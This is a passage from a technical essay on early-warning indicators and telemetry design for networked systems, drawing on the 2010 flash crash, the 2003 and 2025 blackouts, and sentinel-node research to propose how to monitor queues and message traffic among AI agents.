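| Fewest links | 35% | 9% | 0% |

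The right-hand column is the most useful for designing telemetry. The variance of synchrony had a perfect record when Kato and Masuda watched every node, but was almost useless when they watched only a few, however they chose them. An observable that works well on complete data may therefore be worthless when only part of a system is visible. The fluctuations of individual nodes remained much more reliable under partial observation, even with randomly chosen sentinels.

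These percentages don't measure false alarms, because every simulation headed towards a transition. The networks were also small, with 43 to 217 nodes and therefore 3 to 5 sentinels. The same rule would give 6 sentinels for 1,000 nodes, but Kato and Masuda did not test a network of that size. *Observing network dynamics through sentinel nodes* (MacLaren, Barzel and Masuda, 2025) did use 6 sentinels in a 1,000-node network, but for a different task, estimating the average state of the whole network. Across 19 networks and four kinds of dynamics, the average error of its optimized sets was more than 900 times smaller than that of random sets. This comparison leaves out a twentieth network, where the error was mostly small whichever nodes were chosen. In the 1,000-node network, the optimized sets combined nodes with few links and nodes with moderately many, and never included the largest hubs.

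Masuda, Eldo and Bandara (2026), in *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, suggest why so few nodes can be enough. They used about ln N sentinel nodes to reconstruct the state of all N nodes in a network, testing 17 kinds of dynamics on 14 networks. When they varied one condition, such as an infection rate, the nodes' states changed together so regularly that about three numbers or fewer could usually describe the whole network, and a handful of sentinels can supply those. But a population of agents faces changes in load, prices and model versions at the same time, and would probably need more sentinels. A reconstruction rule learned on one kind of dynamics often worked on another, but only within a group of 11 of the 17 kinds. Reconstruction from randomly chosen sentinels sometimes failed catastrophically.

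A snapshot of many nodes can also take the place of a long record of a few. The obvious statistic, the variance across nodes at one moment, is unreliable because nodes with different numbers of links have different states even in a healthy network. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, therefore subtract each node's own healthy level bᵢ from its current state xᵢ:

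V = variance across nodes of (xᵢ − bᵢ)

They tested this on 40 networks under ten conditions that combined different dynamics and causes of tipping. In eight of the ten, the rise in V accelerated significantly before the tipping point in at least 85% of the networks, and in the worst condition it did so in 60%. Performance stayed high even with up to 80% of the nodes missing. Snapshot data may be more practical for slow agents, whose recovery times call for windows of several days.

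All these methods require some knowledge before monitoring starts, and for a population of agents that may be the main obstacle:

| Method | What the observer must already know |
|---|---|
| Nodes with the most or least input | The map of links, the current state of each node's neighbours and the direction of the failure |
| Nodes with the largest fluctuations | A fairly long record of every candidate node |
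| Control theory | The map of links |
| Ranking by slowest recovery | Fluctuations and responses to small disturbances at every candidate location |
| Selection by behaviour, for synchronization | One recording of every node, preferably close to the transition |
| Optimized sets for the average state | The map of links and simulations of the whole network |
| Snapshot against a baseline | The healthy level of each watched node |

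### Candidate observables for agents

None of these studies involved AI agents, so what follows is inference from their results. It covers five quantities that someone could plausibly record: queue length, retry rate, message volume, spending and the similarity of agents' outputs. Different parties hold the data, and each quantity needs a measurement window that suits its recovery time.

Queue length is probably the best of the five for a shared service, because the queue is what fails to recover. The retry rate looks just as relevant, but it reacts late. Take a server that handles 10 requests a second, with clients that retry after 9 seconds, as in the simulated retry storm. If requests arrive at random and take random times to handle, standard queueing formulas give the values below, where ρ is arrivals divided by capacity. (They leave out the extra load from the retries themselves.)

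| Arrivals per second | Mean queue length, ρ/(1 − ρ) | Variance of queue length, ρ/(1 − ρ)² | Requests that time out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 1 in 66 million |
| 9 | 9 | 90 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 9.5 | 19 | 380 | 1 in 90 |

As arrivals rise from 8 to 9 a second, the mean queue length more than doubles and its variance more than quadruples, but the server's owner would still see only about one timeout every 15 minutes. The retry rate is therefore better suited to confirming that the feedback loop has started than to giving early warning of it. As with the hives, the plain average is informative, and an operator should look at it before computing any indicator.

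Queue length can be a misleading measure when a service regulates it. Many services add servers automatically when waiting times grow, so the queue may stay short as load rises, just as a weakening hive stays warm because its bees regulate the temperature. The number of servers in use, or the spare capacity left, would then probably show the strain earlier.

Message volume reflects both the agents' effects on one another and ordinary demand from people, which rises and falls through the day. Demand is Y in the masking formula, and it can easily be the larger term. Dividing message volume by the number of tasks that users start would remove much of the effect of demand. If agents start sending one another more messages for the same amount of work, this ratio rises even on a day when demand is low.

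Spending has the same problem and is usually available only as a periodic total. An hourly total covers 18,000 recovery times of the 200-millisecond service, so it keeps only about 1% of the original fluctuation, according to the formula for averages over long periods, √(2/18,000). Budget limits also regulate spending. Spending could still be useful for slow processes, such as agents hiring other agents over days, for which hourly totals are frequent enough.

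Similarity of outputs is tempting because many agents share a foundation model and may all react in the same way. The natural statistic is covariance, which measures how far two agents fluctuate together. Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, compared it with the variance of single nodes and found that it gave worse warnings. Sampling error is a large part of the difficulty. From L independent samples of two nodes with correlation r, their formula implies

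relative standard error of the covariance = √((1 + 1/r²)/(L − 1))

For r = 1, this is the error of an ordinary variance, 14% with 100 samples. For r = 0.1 it is 101%, so the estimate is useless, and matching the precision of the variance would take about 50 times as many samples. The results of Kato and Masuda also suggest recording the average level of agreement among a few agents, or each agent's own fluctuations, rather than how much the agreement fluctuates. Agents built on the same model will agree a good deal even when nothing is wrong, so their agreement should be compared with its own healthy level, as in the method of Bandara and colleagues. High similarity may be a better indicator of how large a shock could be than of how close the system is to a threshold, since similar agents are likely to act at the same moment.

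Which agents to monitor depends on the type of failure the operator is worried about. For runaway activity, in which busy agents make others busy, simulations by MacLaren and colleagues suggest monitoring agents that receive messages from many busy neighbours. If the concern is that agents will stop supplying one another with work or services, agents with few partners should weaken first. An operator who doesn't know how the agents are connected or which failure is likely could start with a random sample and record each agent's own fluctuations, a measure that detected 82% of the transitions in Kato and Masuda's simulations.

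The owner of a service can also choose among observables by experiment, using an approach similar to that of Ghadami and colleagues. The owner disturbs the service slightly with a brief burst of test calls and records how long each observable takes to return to normal. The slowest to return are the most likely to lie near the failing direction. Far from the threshold, though, a harmless process may be even slower, such as a cache that takes minutes to refill. The owner would therefore have to repeat the test at higher loads and look for observables whose recovery gets slower.

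## Clock time and event time in US electronic trading

Traffic among agents comes in bursts, which raise the variance of many observables whether or not the system has become less stable. Electronic markets are a good place to study this problem, because exchanges record every trade and the pace of trading can multiply within minutes. Regulators have also reconstructed a collapse in the US markets in detail.

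### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, fell 5% in about five minutes and recovered over the next ten. During the recovery, hundreds of shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) fell as low as a penny before rebounding. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) explains how two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events.

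At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts through a program that had no limit on price or time. According to the regulators' joint report, the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, so it sold faster as trading volume rose, and buyers could not keep up. Traders in the share markets also withdrew, partly because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or caused by a data fault. An automatic pause in E-mini trading ended the fall in E-mini prices.

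The order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell, showed early signs of trouble only away from the current price. Offers to buy within about 0.1% of that price stayed steady through the morning and most of the afternoon. Total offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 roughly four minutes later. Traders could see the steady part near the price, but the CFTC needed the full book to find the decline. Berman does not compare these figures with ordinary days, so it is unclear how often an alarm based on total offers to buy would have gone off needlessly.

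The CFTC assembled its records within weeks, because the E-mini trades on a single exchange. The share records took three months, since every exchange had its own formats, and even matching a trade with the price quoted at that moment was difficult. People who knew the data told the investigators that they could not reconstruct trading to the millisecond, so they mostly used totals for each minute. (Regulators later created a common audit trail for this purpose.)

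The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* objects that when prices fall and offers vanish within the same minute, one-minute data can't show which happened first. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. But minute totals were enough to show that the crisis in shares followed the one in the E-mini, because the two were minutes apart. To put two events in order, an analyst needs a sampling interval shorter than the delay between them.

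### Counting events instead of seconds

Event time reduces the effect of bursts. Gillemot, Farmer and Lillo, in *There's more to volatility than volume*, define two such clocks. Transaction time advances by one with each trade, and volume time advances by the size of the trade:

transaction time: τ(tᵢ) = τ(tᵢ₋₁) + 1

volume time: τ(tᵢ) = τ(tᵢ₋₁) + Vᵢ

Here tᵢ is the clock time of trade i, and Vᵢ is the number of shares or contracts in it. For a shared service, the equivalents would be the number of calls and the amount of work they request.

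In the made-up series below, every trade is for one contract and moves the price by one tick, the smallest step the exchange allows. The two event clocks therefore agree. Trading is four times as fast in the last four seconds as in the first four.

| Second | Price change with each contract | Price change over the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 |
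| 5 | +1, +1, −1, +1 | +2 |
| 6 | −1, −1, +1, −1 | −2 |
| 7 | +1, −1, +1, +1 | +2 |
| 8 | −1, +1, −1, −1 | −2 |

The price change over one second has a variance of 1 in the first half and 4 in the second, but the price change per contract has a variance of 1 in both, because only the pace of trading has changed. If a queue's variance rose fourfold because of slower recovery, the queue would be 94% of the way to its threshold in a fold bifurcation, so mistaking faster trading for slower recovery would be a serious error.

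The event clock ran more than twice as fast as usual on the day of the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-mini trading, reports 1,030,204 trades on 6 May, compared with an average of 446,340 a day over the previous three days.

Some bursts remain in event time. Gillemot and colleagues divided trading in AstraZeneca's London shares into windows of 24 trades, which lasted 15 minutes on average but ranged from 14 seconds to 159 minutes. Price changes still stayed large for long periods and small for others. The researchers then shuffled the price changes of individual trades while keeping the real number of trades in each 15-minute period. The shuffled series had milder swings, which matched the real ones less well. They concluded that the pace of trading explains only a small part of the variation in volatility. The rest could reflect either a loss of stability or news.

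An event clock suits a price, which moves when people trade, better than it suits a queue. Suppose the service that recovers in 200 milliseconds receives 200 calls a second, and an analyst measures its queue after every 20 calls, or every 100 milliseconds. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then 0.61. If traffic doubles while the recovery rate stays the same, 20 calls take only 50 milliseconds and the autocorrelation rises to 0.78. Halving the recovery rate would produce the same value if the queue were measured every 100 milliseconds. Falling traffic lowers the autocorrelation and can hide a real slowdown in recovery.

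An operator can choose between clock time and event time by measuring recovery in both during healthy periods, quiet and busy, and keeping the one in which recovery varies less. This requires a record of when each event happened, because the operator can't reconstruct event time within a burst from per-second totals.

### What an event clock loses

Every market has its own event clock. Chang, Pienaar and Gebbie (2020), in *The Epps effect under alternative sampling schemes*, point out that two shares can be synchronised in volume time but only intermittently in clock time, because each trades at its own changing pace. The moment when a thousand E-mini contracts have traded is not the moment when a thousand Procter & Gamble shares have traded. The regulators needed clock times to establish that one crisis followed the other, and operators who want to combine their records need them for the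 same reason.

Changing the clock also does little to improve measurements of similarity. The correlation between two shares tends to weaken as the sampling interval gets shorter, which is known as the Epps effect. One cause is that the shares trade at different moments, so a shared movement appears in one before the other. Chang and colleagues found the effect in clock time, transaction time and volume time, although the correlation grew differently with the interval in each. Similarly, two agents that respond to the same news a second apart would look unrelated in data sampled every 100 milliseconds.

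The choice of which events to count also matters. A clock that counts only trades does not advance while traders place and cancel orders, and Chang and colleagues warn that it can exclude the bursts of orders and cancellations that lead up to trades. For a shared service, counting only completed calls would leave out the calls that clients abandoned.

Event time also doesn't show how many seconds remain before a collapse. If a warning came five windows before a collapse in AstraZeneca's shares, the shortest windows would leave little more than a minute and the longest 13 hours. The time is likely to be shortest during a burst of trading. To find out whether anyone can still act, an operator has to convert the remaining events into seconds at the current pace, which may be rising.

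### VPIN, an indicator in volume time

VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, is a warning indicator built on volume time. It measures what finance researchers call toxicity. Traders who stand ready to buy from and sell to anyone lose money when the people trading with them know more than they do, and if the losses mount, they may withdraw. Since informed traders tend to trade in one direction, VPIN measures how one-sided trading is. An analyst divides trading into n buckets of equal volume V and compares the volume that buyers initiated (B) with the volume that sellers initiated (S):

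VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + |B₂ − S₂| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) / (nV)

If three buckets of 100 contracts contain 60, 30 and 50 buys, the imbalances are 20, 40 and 0, so VPIN is 60/300, or 0.2. The usual choice is 50 buckets, each holding a fiftieth of an average day's volume. One VPIN value then covers about a day of normal trading, but on 6 May, when volume was more than double the recent average, it covered less than half a day.

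Public trade records often omit which side initiated a trade. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, therefore estimate it in bulk. They add up the volume in a short bar, typically one minute, and use the price change ΔP over that bar:

share of buys = Z(ΔP/σ)

Z is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of price changes between bars. If the price rises by one standard deviation, 84% of the bar's volume counts as buying.

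Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara claimed in an earlier paper, *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’* (2010), that VPIN captured rising toxicity in the hours and days before the collapse. The economists Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed its value as a warning. They found that VPIN reached its all-time high after the crash, that it predicted short-run volatility poorly, and that most of its predictive power came from a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley and colleagues published a rejoinder in 2014.

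VPIN could have risen before the crash and still peaked afterwards, so the first objection is not decisive. The mechanical link is more damaging, and a simple calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose that nobody is informed, the price moves at random, σ stays fixed, and every one-minute bar within a bucket has the same volume. The estimated share of buys in each bar is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. If a bucket takes eight minutes to fill, the imbalances in its eight bars partly cancel out, and VPIN is about 0.16. If trading speeds up and the bucket fills in two minutes, it contains only two bars, so less cancels out and VPIN rises to 0.33. VPIN therefore still depends on clock time, because each bar lasts one minute even though the buckets are measured in volume.

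Andersen and Bondarenko argued that anyone adopting such a measure should first compare it with suitable benchmarks. Trading volume is an obvious benchmark, as mean queue length is for a service. Better records would also help. Exchanges record which order initiated each trade, so a regulator with access to their data would not need to guess from prices.

### The Hawkes model

VPIN treats trades as evidence of what traders know. The Hawkes model instead measures how strongly events trigger further events, which makes it more relevant to a population of agents that respond to one another. At any moment t, the expected rate of events is

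λ(t) = μ + n · Σ h(t − tᵢ)

The background rate μ covers events caused by things outside the system, such as news or a user's request. Each past event, at time tᵢ, adds to the rate for a while, and the function h describes how that influence fades. Since the area under h is 1, the branching ratio n is the average number of events that one event triggers directly.

Those events trigger others in turn. If n is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and one outside event leads on average to 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) events, counting itself. In that case, n is also the share of all events that were triggered by other events. If n is above 1, the chain can grow without limit.

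The model connects directly to critical slowing down. If an event's influence fades exponentially over a time τ, the old influence disappears at a rate 1/τ while newly triggered events replace a fraction n of it. A disturbance in the rate of events therefore shrinks at a rate (1 − n)/τ, and the recovery time is τ/(1 − n). With τ at 100 milliseconds, the model gives these values:

| Branching ratio n | Events per outside event | Recovery time | Variance of event counts divided by their mean |
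|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 ms | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 400 ms | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 s | 100 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2 s | 400 |

The last column is 1/(1 − n)², which applies to counts in windows much longer than the recovery time. For events that occur independently, the value is 1. An operator who could estimate n reliably could judge how close the system was to instability from a list of event times alone.

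### Disagreement over the branching ratio

Two groups fitted this model to changes in the E-mini's price and got different values of n. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) defend their earlier estimate of n, 0.7 to 0.8, which came from windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud joined the regular trading hours of two months at a time into one continuous record, and concluded that the market had long operated at or close to n = 1.

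If they were right, the market was always on the edge of instability, and n would be little use as a warning. Filimonov and Sornette argued that flaws in the data and the fitting had produced the result. They generated artificial events with a known branching ratio, added one flaw at a time and refitted the model.

| Flaw in the data | True n | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of gaps between events replaced with gaps twice as long as the longest | 0.7 | 0.98 |
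| Events bundled every second, then spread over one millisecond | 0 or 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Two stretches with different branching ratios joined together | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1 |
| Two stretches whose background rates differ by 40% joined together | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Days of independent events, at the E-mini's real daily rates, joined together | 0 | About 1 |

The result for bundled events comes from a problem with timestamps. Exchanges sent price updates in packages, and the database that Filimonov and Sornette examined stamped each update with the time it was recorded, not the time the change occurred. On one day in October 2002, the packages were about a second apart on average, and processing one could take up to 1.3 seconds. The database gave times in milliseconds, but its errors did not fall to tens of milliseconds until the second half of 2009.

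Analysts often handle identical timestamps by spreading the events at random over a short interval. If that interval is a millisecond but the events took place over a second, every package becomes a tight cluster, and this clustering shows up as triggering in the fitted model. The estimate was 0.86 whether the true value was 0 or 0.5, because it depended only on the average number of events in a package. In the real database, processing delays spread some events out again, which partly offset this error.

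Agent telemetry that arrives in batches would carry the same risk. The remedy is to record the time and its uncertainty at the source. Where that is impossible, Filimonov and Sornette recommend either using only the resolution that the exchange guarantees or repeating the fit with several assumed intervals.

Long gaps distort the estimate for a different reason. The gaps in the table had this effect when h was a power law, whose long tail can stretch to fit an event after a long silence as a slow response to an earlier one. With an exponential h, the estimate stayed near 0.7. In real E-mini data, the longest gap was more than ten times the 99th percentile of gap lengths, compared with about three times in simulated data. An outage in a telemetry system would leave the same kind of gap, so the record should mark outages.

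Regime changes are probably the hardest flaw to avoid. Suppose calls arrive independently, averaging 100 a minute half the time and 300 a minute the other half. The mean count is 200, and the variance is 200 from chance plus 100² from the change of pace, or 10,200. The variance is therefore 51 times the mean, which under the variance formula would imply a branching ratio of 0.86, even though no call triggered another. The E-mini's daily activity varied by a factor of two to five within two months.

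In one test, Filimonov and Sornette applied this to 14 years of data, keeping the real number of price changes on each day but placing them at random times within the day. The fitted n stayed near 1 for almost the whole period. When they left out days on which trading ended early, n was still above 0.8. A standard check of the fit did not reject the model, even though it was wrong.

The fitting procedure can fail too. For March and April 2001, Filimonov and Sornette found two solutions for the same data, one with n = 0.08 and one with n = 1.11. The solution with n = 0.08 fitted much better, but a search from a poor starting point stopped at the other one.

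Short windows create a separate bias because they cut events off from the earlier ones that triggered them, so the model attributes too many events to outside causes. In one of Filimonov and Sornette's simulations, where the true n was 0.99 and an event's influence faded very slowly, fits to 30-minute windows gave values well below 0.99. Their own estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 for the market could therefore be too low if the market has such a long memory. They also concluded that it may be impossible to estimate long-memory effects reliably from such data.

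Later studies also disagreed. In 2014, Hardiman and Bouchaud estimated n from only the mean and variance of event counts in long windows, and again found the market critical. In 2019, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette let the background rate vary flexibly and strongly rejected criticality. The main question is whether slow changes in activity come from outside the market or from traders' responses to one another. Event times alone cannot settle this, because both explanations can produce the same times.

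Knowing what caused a spike in activity can sometimes help. On 18 September 2007, trading in the E-mini spiked at about 2 p.m., when the US central bank announced an unexpectedly large cut in interest rates. Someone who knows about the announcement can count the start of that spike as external. In earlier work, Filimonov and Sornette left out days with scheduled economic announcements for this reason. An operator of agents could likewise keep a calendar of price changes, outages and new model versions.

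Agents' records could make some of this estimation unnecessary. If every call includes a reference to the call or user request that prompted it, an operator can calculate the share of calls prompted by other calls, which equals n while conditions are steady. This would work well for retries and delegated tasks, but it would miss indirect effects, such as one agent filling a queue and causing another to time out.

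### Price jumps shorter than a second

Some events are too short for any of these windows. In 2013, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 sudden jumps in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. A jump counted if the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, a definition that combines event time with clock time. Falls became much more frequent at durations below about 650 milliseconds, and rises below about 950 milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues took this as evidence of a transition to a regime in which machines interact too fast for people to take part.

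Golub, Keane and Poon examined such crashes in the four most volatile months of the same period and blamed market rules, pointing to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader take offers on one exchange without waiting to check for better prices on others. In their account, a single aggressive order can use up the offers on one exchange and move the price through many steps, without any feedback among programs. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared jumps from different years and found that liquidity played the dominant role in causing them, which is at least consistent with the way offers to buy disappeared on 6 May.

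More frequent price samples would show the shape of a jump but not which explanation is right. To determine that, an analyst needs records of individual orders, including each order's type, the exchange that received it and an identifier for the trader. The explanation also affects how much warning earlier data could give. If programs set one another off, the branching ratio might rise before the jump. A single large order is an outside shock, so earlier data could show at most how few offers were waiting to absorb it.

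## Synchronized power-grid sensors after the 2003 blackout

Regulators who reconstructed the 2010 crash mostly used per-minute totals, because records from different exchanges did not line up more precisely. Power engineers had faced the same problem almost seven years earlier, after the 2003 blackout spread across many companies' territories. They responded by building a network of sensors that all get their time from satellites.

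The blackout began shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003 and cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid was still secure at 3:05 p.m., meaning it could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. Over the next hour, high-voltage lines in northern Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down, until the loss of one overloaded line set off a cascade of failures.

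### What the control rooms could not see

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the company that ran those lines, failed just after 2:14 p.m. Measurements kept arriving, but for over an hour nobody in the control room realized that the computers were failing. The company's computer staff knew but did not tell the operators. Some charts in the control room kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading. Frozen data like these can mislead anyone who computes indicators, because their variance is zero and a dead sensor looks like a calm system. Telemetry therefore needs a way to show that it is still updating, such as a counter that advances with every new reading.

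MISO, the organization that coordinated the regional grid, had a different problem. It relied on a state estimator, a program that fits the available measurements to a model of the grid so that staff can test what another failure would do. The program cannot find a solution if the model has the wrong status for an important line. This happened at 12:15 p.m., and the analyst who corrected the error forgot to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on. When colleagues restarted them at about 2:40, the model had the wrong status for a second line, which belonged to a company in a neighbouring coordinator's territory. That line had shut down at 2:02, but nobody had linked its status to MISO's program. MISO's staff did not phone the neighbour to check until about 3:29. The program returned to full automatic operation at 4:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

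Faster sampling would not have fixed these problems. Control centres already exchanged measurements every two to four seconds, and FirstEnergy's data still reached MISO and a neighbouring utility. Operators lacked a current list of which lines were in service across the different companies' networks. Some owners updated the shared outage database only once a day. By 3:46, the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late for that.

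### Putting 800 events in order

The blackout consisted of more than 800 separate events, such as lines and generators switching off. Most of them happened between 4:06 and 4:12 p.m., at a rate of more than one a second. Robertson and Boston (2023) report that clocks in different control areas disagreed by several minutes. More than a hundred events could happen in just two minutes, so investigators could not tell from the timestamps whether a failure in one area came before or after a failure in another. Sampling more often does not help when the clocks disagree. Investigators took three months to reconstruct the sequence.

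The inquiry also depended on companies handing over their data. The US Department of Energy had legal power to collect records, while the Canadian side relied on voluntary disclosure, and investigators signed confidentiality agreements. Even so, the regional control centres often had no data on independently owned power plants, either because they had not recorded it or because they considered it commercially sensitive. The task force recommended that regulators require every generator to submit data in a set format. It also wanted satellite-synchronized recorders at every type of facility whose data a future inquiry might need, and transmission charges to cover the cost.

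### What a synchrophasor measures

Voltage in an alternating-current grid is a wave:

v(t) = A · cos(2πft + φ)

A phasor is a pair of numbers, the wave's size A and its angle φ. The angle is meaningful only relative to an agreed starting time, which a phasor measurement unit gets from GPS satellites. A phasor timed this way is called a synchrophasor. The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI) is a collaboration of the US electricity industry, its reliability body NERC and the Department of Energy. According to its *Synchrophasor Technology Fact Sheet*, the units typically report 30 to 60 times a second and timestamp each record to within a microsecond, whereas older control systems, known as SCADA, often report every four to six seconds.

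Measuring the angle requires that precision because one cycle at 60 Hz lasts only 16.7 milliseconds. A clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 21.6°, and an error of one microsecond shifts it by 0.02°. The industry standard allows a total error of 1%, or about 0.57°. If the clock were the only source of error, it could be off by 26 microseconds.

Engineers want the angle because it shows how hard a connection is working. In the simplest textbook model, the power P that flows between two places with voltages V₁ and V₂ is

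P = (V₁V₂/X) · sin δ

where δ is the difference between their angles and X measures how strongly the lines between them resist the flow. Suppose four identical lines carry a fixed amount of power, and they fail one at a time. Each failure raises X, so δ has to grow. The last column below shows how strongly the grid pushes back when the angle strays a little, which is proportional to (cos δ)/X.

| Lines left | Angle δ | Restoring push (start = 1) |
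|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14° | 1 |
| 3 | 19° | 0.73 |
| 2 | 30° | 0.45 |
| 1 | 90° | 0 |

At 90° the push vanishes, and the grid is at a fold. Real grids usually fail sooner because voltages sag and lines overheat. Stability here falls in jumps, so an indicator that looks for a gradual trend would have little to detect, but the angle still shows how much margin remains after each failure.

Frequency, which measures how fast the angle is changing, is much less informative than the angle itself. Because generators are heavy rotating machines, the grid resembles the rolling ball in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model with inertia. In that model, the ball's position, which corresponds to angle, gave a warning, but its speed, which corresponds to frequency, did not. The few FirstEnergy charts that kept working on 14 August showed mainly frequency, and the task force judged them of little use for running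 the system.

### How slow readings disguise a swing

Parts of a large grid can swing against each other, usually less than once a second. To recognize a swing, an observer needs more than two readings per cycle. Readings every 4 seconds come at a rate of 0.25 Hz, so they can't resolve anything faster than half of that, 0.125 Hz. Faster swings do not disappear from the record, but turn up disguised as slower ones, an effect known as aliasing:

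apparent frequency = |f − k/Δt|

Here f is the true frequency, Δt is the sampling interval, and k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A 0.2 Hz swing repeats every 5 seconds, so readings taken every 4 seconds are four-fifths of a cycle apart. Moving forward four-fifths of a cycle looks the same as moving back one-fifth. After five readings, or 20 seconds, the swing appears to have completed one slow cycle.

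Aliasing also affects the lag-1 autocorrelation, which for a lightly damped swing is approximately exp(−αΔt) · cos(2πfΔt). The last column below gives its value when there is almost no damping (α close to zero).

| True frequency | Cycles between readings | Apparent frequency | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 Hz | 0.2 | 0.05 Hz | 0.31 |
| 0.2 Hz | 0.8 | 0.05 Hz | 0.31 |
| 0.6 Hz | 2.4 | 0.1 Hz | −0.81 |
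| 0.63 Hz | 2.52 | 0.12 Hz | −0.99 |

The first two rows are indistinguishable. In the last two, autocorrelation falls towards −1 as the system loses its damping, so someone waiting for it to rise towards +1 would draw the wrong conclusion. Aliasing mostly preserves variance, because slow readings still catch the swing at different points in its cycle. Engineers can therefore detect a swing that lasts several minutes from the variance of slow data, but they can't recover its true frequency, which would help them identify the cause.

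Slow readings can miss brief swings entirely. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Summary of the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI) Activity Area* compares two records of the same disturbance. In readings taken every 4 seconds, frequency never fell below 60.00 Hz, and only two instruments registered any change, so the disturbance looked like noise. Phasor units recorded a drop to 59.91 Hz and about 7 seconds of oscillation.

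Shared software services could produce the same illusion. If a burst of clients all retry after 9 seconds, their calls peak every 9 seconds. A monitor that reads the queue every 10 seconds would show a slow wave that repeats every 90 seconds, which an engineer might easily mistake for a change in demand.

### Building the network and sharing its data

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, had three demonstration units running when large outages struck the western United States in 1996. The 2003 blackout led to a national programme for the sensors, which had been a research tool until then. The counts below come from Robertson and Boston, NASPI, and *New technology can improve electric power system efficiency and reliability* (2012), an article by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

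| Date | Networked phasor units |
|---|---|
| Early 2006 | 30 sending data to the eastern grid's shared archive |
| 2009 | 200 across North America, all research-grade |
| March 2012 | About 500 |
| October 2014 | Almost 1,700 |
| 2023 | Well over 3,000 in the United States |

In June 2012, the U.S. Department of Energy expected just over 1,100 sensors by 2014. Most of the growth came from $165 million in federal grants under the 2009 economic stimulus law, which private industry matched. If the match was dollar for dollar and the money covered most of the 1,500 new sensors, each cost roughly $200,000, including its share of the network. Most of that probably did not go to the sensors themselves because, according to the EIA, phasor measurement is often just an optional function on standard equipment, and the communications network usually costs more.

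Utilities also needed somewhere to store the data. One 16-channel sensor produces about 400 gigabytes a year. In 2004 a gigabyte of storage cost $20 to $30, so storing a year of data from one sensor cost $8,000 to $12,000. Many utilities had no computer systems that could handle that much data. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, volunteered to store everyone's data for the eastern grid, and NERC began helping to pay for this in 2008. In 2009 the company released its software for free.

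The data passed through concentrators, computers that reject bad records and group the rest by timestamp, so that every value in a group describes the same moment. Local concentrators sent data to regional ones. At first the software had to accept several formats, but in 2005 the industry completed a standard, IEEE C37.118, that set the message format and the permitted measurement error. NASPI had no authority to impose its recommendations. They spread because utilities' experts had helped to write them, and probably also because public money paid for much of the equipment.

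The network has detected events that slower systems missed or would have shown less clearly. After Hurricane Gustav in 2008, the utility Entergy found from phasor data that part of southern Louisiana was running as a separate electrical island. In 2006, the Tennessee Valley Authority began using phasor data to watch for oscillations at a large power plant. A program measured the average size of the oscillations over each interval of 2 to 4 seconds and passed that number to the old control system, which raised an alarm if the average grew too large. Operators of shared services could copy this design by having each service compute the variance of its queue from readings every 100 milliseconds and export a single figure per window. This avoids aliasing and reveals little about individual customers.

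The sensors have most clearly improved investigations. They did not prevent a 2011 blackout in the US Southwest, but investigators had the sequence of events within eight hours. The sequence alone did not establish the cause, and the EIA described the inquiry as still under way in March 2012.

The evidence that the technology can prevent blackouts is weaker. NASPI reports that analysts believe it could have stopped the 2003 blackout. This is plausible because large phase-angle differences would have shown other companies that Ohio was in trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff already had useful data they weren't looking at. MISO estimated that phasor applications would make blackouts on that scale a once-in-30-years event instead of once in 20, a difference too small to confirm without many decades of records.

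### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarizes its timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | A 0.63 Hz oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
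| 12:19 to 12:22 | A 0.2 Hz oscillation, in which large areas of the European grid swung against each other |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
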